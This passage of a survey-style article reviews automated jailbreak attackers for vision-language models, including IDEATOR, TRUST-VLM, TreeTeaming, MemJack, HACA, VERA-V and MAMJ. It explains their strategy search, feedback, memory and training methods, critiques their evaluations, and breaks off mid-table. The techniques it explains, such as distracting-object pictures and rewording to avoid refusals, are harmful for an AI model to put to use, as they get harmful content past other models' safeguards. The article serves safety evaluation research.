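The IDEATOR team used their attacker to build a fixed test, VLJailbreakBench, with 3,654 picture-and-prompt pairs. Gemini wrote 20 harmful requests for each of 46 subcategories, and two other models filtered out any that were harmless, leaving 916. For the base set, MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5, and the team kept one successful pair per request. For the harder challenge set, Gemini models attacked GPT-4o mini, and the team kept up to three successful pairs per request.

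They then sent every pair to 11 VLMs, using the versions available in February 2025. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking judged the answers. The figures are the share of pairs that succeeded, averaged across 12 topics.

| Model | Base set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 20.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.0% | 71.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 29.1% | 68.7% |
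| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 53.4% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 26.5% | 64.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.8% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.9% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 8.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1% | 19.7% |

Every model did worse on the challenge set, often much worse. GPT-4o's score rose from 8.5% to 46.3% without any change to the model, so a low score on a fixed test can mean that a weak attacker wrote it. The attacker also practised on a different model for each set, which may explain part of the increase.

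GPT-4o mini tops the table partly because the challenge set contains only pairs that had already worked on it, as *IDEATOR* acknowledges. More surprisingly, its rate was only 72%, so about a quarter of the pairs that had once succeeded failed when the team sent them again. The model may have answered differently the second time, or the judge may have been stricter. Either way, one success doesn't show that a test case works reliably. The Gemini results also need some caution, since Gemini models wrote the attacks and one of them judged the answers.

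### Sorting refusals into types

*TRUST-VLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises Arondight for making little use of the target's responses. Its own system has a more elaborate feedback step than IDEATOR but gives the attacker less freedom.

The attacker is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a text-only language model, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium again makes the pictures. For each of six harm categories, the attacker gets eight examples to imitate. In each round, it picks a specific harmful activity, then writes a caption for a picture of it and two "tips", or indirect hints about the activity. A program inserts the tips into a prompt that is the same for every test case. Two moderation models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, check the target's answer, and the round succeeds if either one classifies it as harmful.

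If both classify it as safe, MD-Judge also writes an analysis of the answer. A small classifier then scores the answer against eight types, such as a refusal, a change of subject or general safety education, and scores the analysis against eight others. Each type that scores above 0.75 triggers an instruction that Chen and colleagues wrote in advance, and the attacker receives all the triggered instructions together.

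Suppose the activity is "a request the model should refuse". The attacker writes a caption and two tips, and the generator draws the picture. The target replies that it can't help and adds safety advice. Neither judge flags this, so the test case has failed. The classifier labels the reply as a refusal and the analysis as containing safety guidance. The stored instruction for the first label is to change the wording that triggered the refusal, and the instruction for the second is to steer away from safety advice. The attacker rewrites the caption and tips but keeps the activity, the generator draws a new picture, and the target receives the revised test case. If a judge flags the new answer, the system records the success and moves on to another activity. Otherwise, the attacker revises again.

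IDEATOR's attacker receives the refusal and the picture and generates its own diagnosis of why the attempt failed. TRUST-VLM's attacker receives only its previous caption and tips and the instructions, so it can't check whether the generator drew what the caption described.

The instructions don't seem very specific either. In tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B, the judge's analysis triggered an average of 5.3 to 6.6 of the eight possible instructions, depending on the harm category. If most of the instructions apply nearly every time, the attacker gets much the same advice whatever went wrong. Chen and colleagues interpret the similar averages across categories as a sign that the method generalises.

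### What TRUST-VLM found, and at what cost

Chen and colleagues tested four open models and GPT-4o. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, 95% of 200 test cases eventually drew a harmful answer. On GPT-4o, with its input and output filters running, the rate was 82.04% over 200 rounds, ranging from 56% for sexual content to 96% for illegal activity. The simple average of the six categories is 78.1%, so the 82.04% figure presumably pools all the rounds. The paper reports results for Phi-3-Vision, DeepSeek-VL-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B mainly in charts. For every open model and category, the attacker needed fewer than seven revisions on average to succeed.

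These rates are calculated per round, and a round can include many attempts. Chen and colleagues tried limits from zero to 50 revisions per test case, but their description of the experimental settings doesn't give the limit for the main results. The comparison with fixed datasets is therefore uneven. RTVLM's questions succeeded only 24% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-13B, but each had a single attempt.

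The comparison with Arondight has a different problem, which is that it mixes results from two models. Liu and colleagues hadn't released their code, so Chen and colleagues used the published numbers. For three harm categories on Qwen-VL, they report 98%, 98% and 100% for TRUST-VLM and 82%, 35% and 92% for Arondight. But those are Arondight's results on GPT-4. Its results on Qwen-VL were 22%, 9% and 35%. The correct figures would make TRUST-VLM's lead look larger, but the two teams used different judges and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the two methods compare.

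The revision step contributes most to TRUST-VLM's success rate. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the rate rose quickly over the first few revisions, reached about 90% or more in most categories within ten, and then levelled off. But the version with zero revisions gets neither feedback nor second attempts, so this experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from each. A fair test would give the attacker the same number of attempts with no feedback instructions, or with random ones. IDEATOR's results are a reason not to assume that the instructions account for most of the gain.

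Other parts of the design affect variety more than success. When the attacker had one example to imitate instead of eight, its success rate rose from 95% to 97%, but the diversity score fell from 0.88 to 0.71 for the prompts and from 0.50 to 0.39 for the pictures. Detectors flagged 19% of the prompts as toxic, up from about 12%. Using one tip instead of two had much the same effect. A developer looking for many different failures, or for ones that a toxicity filter wouldn't catch, would want to keep the extra examples and the second tip, though an attacker that only needs a high success rate could do without them.

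The pipeline took a little over 70 seconds on average to produce a successful test case, running on four graphics processors. The language model's writing took more than 90% of that time, and the pictures took about six seconds. Self-harm cases took the longest to write. The attacker model's own safety training occasionally led it to refuse to write the tips or captions, which added some delay.

### The strategies stay fixed

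In Arondight and TRUST-VLM, people choose the attack strategy before the run starts. Arondight always pairs a toxic picture with a related prompt, and a human-written template helps produce the picture. TRUST-VLM always shows an activity, gives hints about it and asks the same question. Its designers also supplied the list of possible refusals and the response to each. If a target resists the whole strategy, the attacker can only keep rewording it. Li and colleagues criticized both systems for this when they introduced TreeTeaming, which has a model invent the strategies as well as the test cases.

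The criticism applies less to IDEATOR, whose attacker chooses its own strategies. Its attacks included role-play, emotional manipulation and text inside pictures. But this variety comes from what the attacker model already knows and from the examples in its instructions. Each time the attacker starts over, it receives the request but no record of earlier starts, so it may repeat an approach that has just failed. It also doesn't save successful approaches for the next request.

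## How do attackers find new strategies?

An attacker with several strategies has to choose between exploiting the one that has worked best so far and exploring others. Exploring wastes some attempts, but an attacker that only exploits may never find a better strategy, and it will keep failing on requests where its usual strategy doesn't work.

An attacker can break more requests with several different strategies than with variants of one. Suppose four strategies each work on 40% of requests. If their failures were independent, together they would break 87% of requests (1 − 0.6⁴). Four variants of a single strategy would mostly fail on the same requests, so their total would stay much closer to 40%. Real sets of strategies fall somewhere between these two cases.

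Attackers that pursue only harmful answers tend to explore too little. In an extreme case, an early text attacker built by Perez and colleagues repeatedly asked questions about being invisible. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in newer text attackers, which can keep selecting one effective family of attacks when they rely on a single harmfulness score.

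### Choosing from a fixed list

A simple compromise is epsilon-greedy (ε-greedy) selection. With probability ε, the attacker picks a strategy at random. Otherwise, it picks the one with the best record.

With three strategies and ε = 0.15, an ε-greedy attacker chooses at random in about 15 of 100 attempts, or about five per strategy. It uses the favourite for the other 85, which brings the favourite's total to about 90. Suppose the favourite works half the time, while another strategy would work 80% of the time but happened to fail on its first two tries. An attacker that always chose the strategy with the best record would never use that one again. The ε-greedy attacker tries it about five more times, which is usually enough for its measured success rate to overtake the favourite's.

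ARMs, a 2025 attacker for VLMs, combines ε-greedy selection with a layered memory of earlier attacks. Its developers proposed 11 new strategies and integrated 17 attack algorithms. According to Zhao and colleagues, it connects to these through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving a model access to outside tools. The ARMs team reports an average gain of 52.1% in success rate over its baselines. That average doesn't separate the effect of the memory and selection rule from the effect of the 11 strategies that people added.

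Quality-diversity search compares each attack only with others of the same kind, so a very effective attack can't displace attacks of other kinds. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced this method to text red-teaming. The attacker keeps its prompts in a grid, with axes such as the type of harm and the style of attack, and each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. In each round, the attacker modifies a random prompt from the grid, and the new version enters the grid only if it beats the prompt already in its cell.

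In Rainbow Teaming, the grid holds individual prompts. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over strategies instead and labels each cell with a strategy and an encoding. This makes the search space smaller, but a developer can use the labels to sort the failures by cause.

Neither ε-greedy selection nor a grid can add a kind of attack that nobody listed beforehand. Exploring with ε-greedy selection means retrying neglected strategies, while exploring with a grid means filling cells that people have already defined.

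### Growing a tree of strategies

TreeTeaming, the attacker that Li and colleagues built for VLMs, can add new strategies to its own list. It arranges them in a tree. The root is the overall aim of getting the VLM to produce unsafe content, the branches are broad categories such as exploiting cognitive biases, and the leaves are strategies specific enough to carry out. Each leaf has a description of about 80 to 120 words that specifies what kind of picture and prompt the actuator should make.

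A run starts with one worked example. The orchestrator uses it to write one to three categories containing three to six strategies in total. The system tests each strategy on 50 requests drawn at random from a set of 500, then records the strategy's success rate and most common reason for failure.

Each later round either improves an existing strategy or adds a new one. The orchestrator goes through the strategies from most to least successful, looking for one that exceeds a threshold and has been rewritten fewer than two times. It rewrites that strategy's description to address the most common failure, and the system tests the new version. If no strategy qualifies, the orchestrator reads the whole tree and writes a strategy meant to differ from all the others, which it can put in an existing category or a new one.

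The threshold is

τ = max{τ_initial(1 − N_total/N_max), τ_min}

where N_total is the number of strategies written so far and N_max is the most the run allows. Li and colleagues set τ_initial to 0.4, N_max to 15 and τ_min to 0.1. With five strategies in the tree, the threshold is 0.4 × (1 − 5/15), or about 0.27, so a strategy must succeed on more than 27% of its test requests to earn a rewrite. With twelve strategies, the first term falls to 0.08 and the floor of 0.1 takes over.

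The rule therefore adapts to the target. If the target model is weak, most early strategies beat the threshold, and the orchestrator improves them before looking for others. Few strategies beat the threshold against a strong model, so the orchestrator keeps generating new ones. As the tree fills up, it becomes more likely to improve mediocre strategies.

The starting threshold seems to matter little. Raising τ_initial from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the attack success rate on Gemma-3-27B from 92.0% to 89.6%, a difference of 12 of the 500 requests. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a more resistant target, attacks succeeded slightly more often with a τ_initial of 0.6 (79.2% instead of 78.0%). Li and colleagues think this suggests that attacks on safer models need more exploration. That is plausible, but a difference of six requests is weak evidence.

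### Two kinds of feedback

When a TreeTeaming test case fails, a language model classifies the target's answer, for instance as a direct refusal, an evasion or an answer that wasn't harmful enough. The actuator uses this classification to revise the test case, up to five times. TRUST-VLM's feedback step is similar, but TreeTeaming's actuator can also change how it edits the picture.

After the system tests a strategy, the same model identifies the most common type of failure, and the orchestrator uses this to guide the rewrite. If most failures are direct refusals, the strategy may be too obvious. If the target answers but says nothing harmful, the strategy may hide the request too well for the target to detect it. Rewording individual test cases wouldn't fix either problem.

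This works only if the recorded success rates are accurate, which is one reason for the consistency checker described earlier. Without the checker, when the actuator draws the wrong picture for a good strategy, the failures count against the strategy, and the orchestrator may abandon it. On Gemma-3-27B, the checker raised the overall success rate from 86.2% to 92.0%, a somewhat smaller gain than on GPT-4o.

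### What the tree contributes

When Li and colleagues replaced the tree with a flat list, the orchestrator still received every existing strategy before generating a new one, but without categories to guide it. The diversity score in the table measures how evenly the strategies' descriptions are spread out, and a higher score means more variety.

| Target | Success with tree | Success with flat list | Diversity with tree | Diversity with flat list |
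|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.4% | 94.8% | 2.719 | 2.602 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.0% | 87.8% | 2.731 | 2.608 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 71.8% | 2.705 | 2.538 |

Diversity fell by a similar amount on all three targets, while success fell by 1.6 to 15.8 percentage points. This is probably because nearly any strategy works on the weaker targets, so repeating one barely lowers success. GPT-4o blocks more strategies, so the attacker needs alternatives. If so, the tree is most useful on the models that are hardest to test, though three targets are too few to be sure.

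Li and colleagues' way of counting successes also favors attackers with more strategies. They define the success rate as successful attacks divided by total queries, and report that it rises as the attacker adds strategies, which suggests that a request counts as a success if any strategy works on it. With 15 strategies and five revisions of each test case, that could allow 75 or more attempts per request, so the 87.6% success rate is a poor measure of how well any single strategy works. In the paper's diagram of a tree, the strategies have success rates around 40%.

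Inventing strategies doesn't seem to be the main bottleneck. On Qwen3-VL-235B, a stronger actuator helped about twice as much as a stronger orchestrator. The gap was wider on Qwen3-VL-8B, where upgrading the actuator to Qwen3-Max raised success from 78.0% to 85.8%, while the same upgrade to the orchestrator raised it only to 79.8%. Neither upgrade made much difference against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where even the best combination of models raised success only from 61.6% to 65.0%.

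### Remembering what worked on other images

TreeTeaming's tree records how well each strategy does overall, while MemJack, an attacker introduced in *Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), records which strategy suits which picture. MemJack uses ordinary photographs without editing them. A planner model finds something in the photograph, such as an object or a relation between people, and links it to a harmful goal. An attacker model then writes a question that seems to be about the picture but is meant to achieve that goal.

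MemJack has six preset angles for these questions, including hypothetical reasoning and first-person role-play. It switches angles after two consecutive failures with the same one. When it has used all six, or its budget for that part of the picture, the planner picks something else in the photograph and a new goal to go with it. This exploration follows a fixed rule, with no random element such as ε.

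The memory covers all the images the attacker has seen. For a new image and goal, it ranks stored experiences by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

Similarity measures how closely the new image and goal match the stored ones, Q measures how useful the experience has been, and λ sets the balance between them. After each use, Q moves part of the way towards the latest harm score r, by Q ← Q + β(r − Q), so one lucky success can't dominate the ranking for long. If β were 0.2, an experience with a Q of 0.5 would rise to 0.6 after a fully harmful answer (r = 1), then fall to 0.48 after a completely safe one (r = 0).

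On 5,000 photographs, MemJack got at least one unsafe answer from Qwen3-VL-Plus for 71.5% of the images within 20 rounds. Chen and colleagues then removed one component at a time and tested each version on 100 of the images, again with 20 rounds:

| Version | Images with an unsafe answer | Average rounds to success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72% | 5.38 |
| Without the filter for likely refusals | 70% | 5.36 |
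| Without diagnosing failures | 67% | 6.19 |
| Without choosing a new goal | 66% | 6.27 |
| Without memory | 38% | 9.11 |

The version without diagnosis gives the attacker the same number of attempts but less help in interpreting its failures. TRUST-VLM lacked this kind of comparison. With diagnosis, the attack succeeded on five more images in 100, which fits the evidence from IDEATOR that reading a refusal helps only a little.

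Memory had a far larger effect, adding successes on 34 of the 100 images, but the gain may not all come from better strategies. MemJack chooses its own harmful goal for each image, so it can learn from past successes which goals the target tends to answer, as well as how to ask. An attacker that steers towards the easiest harms would score well on this measure without learning any new way around the model's defences. The 100 images also came from the earlier run of 5,000, and the paper doesn't say whether the memory was empty when the second test began. If it still held records from that run, MemJack could draw on its earlier attacks on the same images.

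A text-only study gives cleaner evidence that memory can help, because the attacker doesn't choose its own goals. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes MemoAttack, which stores attacks as reusable skills and can change them or create new ones. As MemoAttack worked through 400 goals in sequence against Qwen3.5, its average number of attempts per goal, measured over the most recent 50 goals, fell from 19.7 to 10.9.

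An attacker can also rely too much on memory. MemJack did best on things in photographs for which it had 13 to 20 earlier records, and worse on those with more. Chen and colleagues suggest that memories about very common things are too general to fit a particular image. Three of the six angles also accounted for about 75% of attempts.

MemJack's success rate varies a lot by target. On the same 100 images, it was 82% against Mistral-Medium-3, 68% against Llama-3.2-11B and 35% against Gemini-3-Flash. Extending the limit from 20 to 100 rounds raised the rate against Qwen3-VL-Plus to 90%.

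### Recombining parts of known attacks

The attacker that Zhao and colleagues built, HACA (Hierarchical Atomic Combination Attack), neither invents strategies nor selects whole ones. With the help of a language model, its developers broke published attacks into 30 small units. Half apply to text and half to images, and each half has three layers with five units in each:

- Structural units change how information is arranged, for example by spreading it over several panels of a picture.
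- Semantic units change how the request expresses its purpose, for example by presenting it as a case study.
- Syntactic units change the characters or pixels themselves, for example by shuffling pieces of an image.

For each request, a planner model picks one unit from every layer for the text and one from every layer for the image. With six choices and five options for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. The planner is instructed to choose text and image units that support each other and to avoid combinations in which one unit would spoil another. A language model then writes the prompt, and an image generator makes the picture.

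The paper calls this planner "history-aware", but its formula for selecting units takes only the request and the library as inputs, and the paper describes no memory of past attempts. HACA retries until it succeeds or reaches ten queries, but retrying alone doesn't mean it learns from earlier attempts.

Zhao and colleagues tested 350 harmful requests in seven categories. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as success. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded. HADES is a hand-designed attack that uses harmful pictures, and VLGuard is a version of LLaVA-1.5 with extra safety training.

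| Target | No attack | HADES | IDEATOR | HACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 16.0% | 67.1% | 81.4% | 99.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 33.4% | 78.6% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| VLGuard | 30.0% | 45.7% | 61.4% | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 14.6% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 34.4% | 64.6% | 97.7% |

HACA averaged 95.5% and beat FigStep and two other hand-designed attacks, QR-Attack and SI-Attack, on every target. Zhao and colleagues also list TreeTeaming as a baseline but report no results for it, so we can't tell from this study whether recombining known parts works better than growing a tree. Although VLGuard is small and much older than GPT-5, it resisted HACA better. Targeted safety training may explain this, but VLGuard may also be too weak to understand some of the more complicated test cases.

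The HADES and IDEATOR figures should be read with caution. For every target except GPT-5, the average harm score in a category predicts the success rate almost perfectly. A score of 3.54 appears with a success rate of 68% four times, across four models and both methods, and a score of 4.00 appears with 82% another four times. Fifty separately judged answers would normally produce more scatter, as they do for SI-Attack. The paper doesn't explain the pattern. The GPT-5 results don't show it, so they are the safer basis for comparing HACA with these two methods.

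### Does the planner matter?

Most of HACA's success seems to come from combining units at all, rather than from choosing them well. Against GPT-5, random combinations succeeded on 47 of 50 requests about illegal activities, while the planner's choices succeeded on all 50. The planner needed fewer queries, averaging 1.90 compared with 3.24 for random combinations.

Zhao and colleagues also counted how often the planner used each unit against GPT-5. Over 947 queries, it used 17 of the 30 units regularly, another seven between one and 14 times, and six never. The 17 regular units allow only 432 combinations, compared with 15,625 for all 30. About 52% of the queries succeeded, but HACA eventually broke 97.7% of requests because it can make up to ten queries per request.

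The paper's counts don't fully support its statement that the units the planner chose most often consistently performed better. Among the semantic units for text, the planner most often wrapped the request in a metaphor, which succeeded in 43% of 421 attempts. Presenting the request as a case study succeeded in 62% of 367 attempts. The planner may have used metaphors for harder requests, which would lower their success rate. Still, a rule that tracked results, such as ε-greedy selection, would have tested whether to switch. It would also have tried the rarely used units more often. This would help because two failures in two attempts are very little evidence of how well a unit works.

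### Are the new strategies really new?

HACA's units come from published attacks, so only the combinations can be new. TreeTeaming claims to discover new strategies that are more diverse than all the known ones combined. To test this, Li and colleagues collected 15 published methods, including FigStep, Arondight and TRUST-VLM, and compared them with the strategies TreeTeaming generated. They used CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space, to turn each strategy's name and prompt into a vector, then measured how far apart the vectors were.

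| Strategies compared | Distance, published | Distance, TreeTeaming on GPT-4o | Evenness, published | Evenness, TreeTeaming on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.205 | 1.604 | 1.612 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.268 | 2.282 | 2.301 |
| 15 | 0.263 | 0.275 | 2.694 | 2.705 |

With five strategies, the published methods were further apart than TreeTeaming's, but with fifteen, TreeTeaming's were further apart by about 5% in this comparison. Li and colleagues report a gain of 7.2% at that size. These differences are too small to show that the system explores much more widely than human researchers have. Still, one automated run, starting from one example, produced strategies about as varied as 15 methods from separate research papers. The flat list did not produce this much variety on GPT-4o, where its evenness score was 2.538.

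A more basic problem is that the measure uses only text. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no established method measures diversity across text and images together. Two strategies could have very different descriptions and produce nearly the same picture, or similar descriptions and very different pictures. Li and colleagues also plotted test cases using vectors for both text and images, and the cases formed separate clusters by strategy. This shows that the strategies differ in practice, but the plot doesn't give a number to compare with published methods.

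*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit with 37 attack methods, measures diversity in much the same way, as the average distance between the vectors of successful prompts. By this measure, one trick applied to many topics can look diverse because the prompts differ in subject.

A set of strategies can be diverse without being novel, because each one may closely resemble a published strategy even if they differ widely from one another. A direct test of novelty would measure the distance between each new strategy and the most similar published one, or check whether a defence built against the published methods also stops the new ones.

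Li and colleagues noticed that several successful strategies in TreeTeaming's trees distracted the target model with something harmless. They applied the idea to existing attacks by adding a conspicuous harmless object to the pictures. This raised FigStep's success rate from 3.4% to 87.5% on GPT-4o and from zero to 51.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success rates rose by similar amounts for pictures from MM-SafetyBench, another fixed test set.

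The search found something valuable if the added object caused those gains, but the comparison can't show that it did. An image-editing model redrew the pictures to add the object, and the comparison doesn't include pictures redrawn without it. Redrawing can make the writing in a picture slightly harder to read, and Song and colleagues found that this alone can reduce refusals. Distraction also wasn't a new idea, since the 15 published methods included CS-DJ, which the OpenRT toolkit classifies as "multi-level visual distraction". People, rather than the search, recognised the pattern in the trees and turned it into a general method.

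People also set the limits of the search by giving TreeTeaming its aim, its seed example and its 11 image tools. Li and colleagues say that the choice of seed has little effect on the final strategies, but their ablations don't test this. The tools probably matter more. They include rotating, flipping and overlaying images, the operations used in published attacks such as MML and JOOD. An attacker with these tools may well rediscover those attacks, and it can't carry out a strategy that needs an operation it lacks.

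Some text-only attackers loosen this limit by writing their own code. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent edits a Python program that generates the attacks, so it can change the method itself as well as the wording. EvoSynth, another attacker that evolves code, succeeded on 99% of requests with GPT-5.2 in the OpenRT tests, more than any other attack. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it reached 74%, just behind the image attack MML at 75%. Two other attackers that search for strategies did much worse in the same tests. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 21.5% of requests with GPT-5.2 and 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Rainbow Teaming on 0.5% and 12%. Wang and colleagues ran all of these with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker model, so a stronger attacker model can't explain EvoSynth's lead.

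## What is gained by training the attacker or letting it plan a conversation?

TreeTeaming and MemJack store what they learn outside the attacker model and add it to the model's prompt. Training instead changes the attacker's weights, so each success makes similar attacks more likely.

An attacker can also use a multi-turn attack, in which the target receives the earlier messages and its own replies along with each new message. This lets the attacker start with something harmless and work towards the harmful request. IDEATOR instead starts a new conversation for each attempt, so the target receives only one message at a time.

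### Training the image generator

*Reinforced Diffuser for Red Teaming Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training an image generator would make its pictures more effective attacks. The system, Red Team Diffuser, gives the open VLM LLaVA a picture and the start of a sentence to continue, without asking for help with anything harmful. The attack succeeds if a classifier detects insults, obscenity or other toxic language in the continuation.

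First, Gemini writes a picture description for each sentence, with its safety settings turned off. It keeps writing new ones as long as each draws a more toxic continuation than the last. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. The training treats each step as an action, but gives a reward only for the finished picture:

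R = R_tox + λR_align

R_tox is the average of six toxicity scores for the continuation. R_align measures how closely LLaVA's description of the picture matches the description given to the generator, which keeps the pictures recognisable.

The table shows how many of the 132 sentences used in training got a toxic continuation.

| Attack | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| No attack | 58.0% |
| Untrained generator | 55.7% |
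| Untrained generator with the best descriptions | 64.1% |
| Trained generator with the best descriptions | 68.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 10.7 percentage points compares the last row with the first. Better descriptions account for 6.1 of those points, and training adds the other 4.6, or about six sentences. The 4.6 points may overstate the effect of training, because 68.7% is the best result from three settings of λ. The other two gave 62.6% and 63.4%, slightly below the result for better descriptions without training.

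Wang and colleagues also report gains of 8.9 points on sentences outside the training set, 5.1 on Gemini and 26.8 on a Llama model. The attack therefore isn't specific to LLaVA, but there is little evidence that training the generator helps.

### Learning a distribution of attacks

*VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2025) trained the model that writes the attacks. For each test case, the attacker writes two texts. A program renders the first as writing in a picture, and an image generator draws the scene described in the second. The target receives both pictures in a single composite image, along with unrelated images meant to distract it. The typed prompt is always the same harmless instruction.

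For any harmful request, some pairs of texts are far more likely than others to get a harmful answer. Ideally, the attacker would draw each pair according to its probability given that the attack succeeded, but there are too many pairs to calculate that distribution. Variational inference, a standard method for such problems, takes a simpler distribution that is easy to draw from and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the unknown one. In VERA-V, the simpler distribution is the attacker model, which already assigns a probability to everything it could write.

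Write x for a pair of texts and y* for a harmful answer. By Bayes' rule, the unknown distribution P(x | y*) is proportional to P(y* | x)P(x). The attacker's distribution q is closest to it when this average, taken over pairs drawn from q, is as large as possible:

E[log P(y* | x) + log P(x) − log q(x)]

The first term rewards pairs that are likely to get a harmful answer, and the second rewards plausible text. The third rewards pairs to which the attacker assigns a low probability, which stops it from repeating one successful attack. Arondight's reward has a similar term. A black-box attacker can't calculate P(y* | x), so it uses a judge's score between 0 and 1 instead.

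In VERA-V, the attacker sends eight pairs at a time. If none succeeds, training makes the higher-scoring pairs more likely, and the attacker draws another eight. It stops at the first success or after five batches, so each request takes at most 40 queries. Training starts from scratch for each new request, so VERA-V is closer to a search for attacks on one request than to teaching the attacker a skill it keeps.

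VERA-V succeeded on 67.75% of 200 requests with GPT-4o, averaged over two judges. Liao and colleagues also compared the trained attacker with an untrained one that got at least as many attempts, which the TRUST-VLM study did not do. On 50 requests with GPT-4o mini, the trained attacker succeeded on 66% and the untrained one on 8%.

This is the clearest evidence that training an attacker can work better than repeated attempts without training, and the gain is surprisingly large given at most four useful rounds of weight changes. One likely reason is that the judge's score shows which failed attempts came closest. However, the untrained attacker was a weak baseline. CS-DJ, a fixed attack that also uses distracting images, succeeded on about 31% of the full set of 200 requests with the same target.

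Training the attacker more often doesn't help if each update is based on too little evidence. With a fixed budget of 40 queries, the attacker succeeded on 80% of 50 requests when trained in batches of eight, 72% with batches of four and 36% with batches of two. Removing the penalty that preserves variety lowered success from 80% to 62%.

Once trained, the attacker can produce many more attacks on the same request. In a test on a random subset of requests, 70% of 100 new samples succeeded. This could help a developer who has found one failure and wants many examples of it.

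Pairs that VERA-V developed against a well-defended model also transferred better to other models. Pairs developed against GPT-4o mini succeeded on 43% of requests to GPT-4o and 66% of requests to the open model InternVL3-8B. Pairs developed against the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded on only 16.5% of requests to GPT-4o mini.

The attack withstands some defences better than others, although Liao and colleagues describe it as resilient. A filter that reads text in images lowered its success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 80% to 70%. ETA, which checks and corrects the model's behaviour as it answers, lowered it to 22%.

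### Comparing attacks on the same request

Training one attacker on many requests creates a new problem. An attack on an easy request may score well even if it is clumsy, so the raw score is a poor guide to what the attacker should learn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, compares each attack only with others on the same request. If the attacker makes several attacks with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, the advantage of attack k is

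A_k = (R_k − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose an attacker writes four plans for one request, and they receive rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and each reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two failed plans get an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1, and the two successful plans get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1. Training makes the successful plans more likely and the failed ones less likely.

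If only one of the four plans succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73 and each failure's is about −0.58, so a rare success has more influence. If all four fail with a reward of 0, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. Well-defended targets are therefore hard to learn from unless the reward also distinguishes between failures.

### Better instructions or better weights?

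*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking (MAMJ), a method that improves both the attacker's instructions and its weights. The attacker, an open VLM called Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, writes a text prompt as well as a description for an image generator.

The first stage changes only the instructions. The attacker tries three requests, and a critic model explains each failure. Another model reads the explanations and rewrites the instructions. The system keeps the new version only if it does better on the same three requests, then tests it on 26 others. When choosing which version to rewrite next, the system favours those that have the best result on the largest number of these 26 requests. A version that is mediocre on average can therefore still be chosen if it succeeds on requests where the others fail.

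The second stage keeps the best instructions fixed and trains the attacker's weights with GRPO, using GPT-4o as the target. Unlike VERA-V's attacker, this one needs no further training for new requests.

The table shows the share of 1,680 requests from MM-SafetyBench that succeeded. IDEATOR used the same attacker model and image generator as MAMJ, but three rounds per request instead of two. AdaShield and VLMGuard-R1 add safety instructions to the target's input, while Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard check its answers.

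| Target | IDEATOR | MAMJ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.7% | 79.3% |
| Seed 2.0 (ByteDance) | 62.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o with AdaShield | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o with VLMGuard-R1 | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard 4 | 41.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o with LlavaGuard | 49.6% | 64.2% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly lower rates for the first three targets (81.0%, 78.9% and 82.3%). The paper also reports identical FigStep results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-4o in all 13 harm categories, which looks like a copying error.

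MAMJ trained only on GPT-4o but did about as well on Gemini and Seed. But defences reduced its lead. AdaShield lowered MAMJ's success rate by 29 points and IDEATOR's by 14, leaving them less than five points apart. MAMJ hadn't trained against any of these defences, so some of what it learned may have been specific to undefended models. Cui and colleagues didn't test whether training against a defence would restore the lead.

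MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR also varied by type of harm. On GPT-4o, its success rate for requests about government decisions was 85.2%, compared with 26.9% for IDEATOR. For illegal activity, its rate was slightly lower than IDEATOR's (87.6% against 89.7%). Training helped most where IDEATOR was weak, and some of these areas were among the milder categories. MAMJ's lead was also smaller on the SafeBench benchmark, at 8.8 points compared with 20.2 on MM-SafetyBench. The training requests followed MM-SafetyBench's method, which may explain part of the difference.

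Cui and colleagues tested each stage separately on GPT-4o:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Generic instructions, untrained weights | 35.4% |
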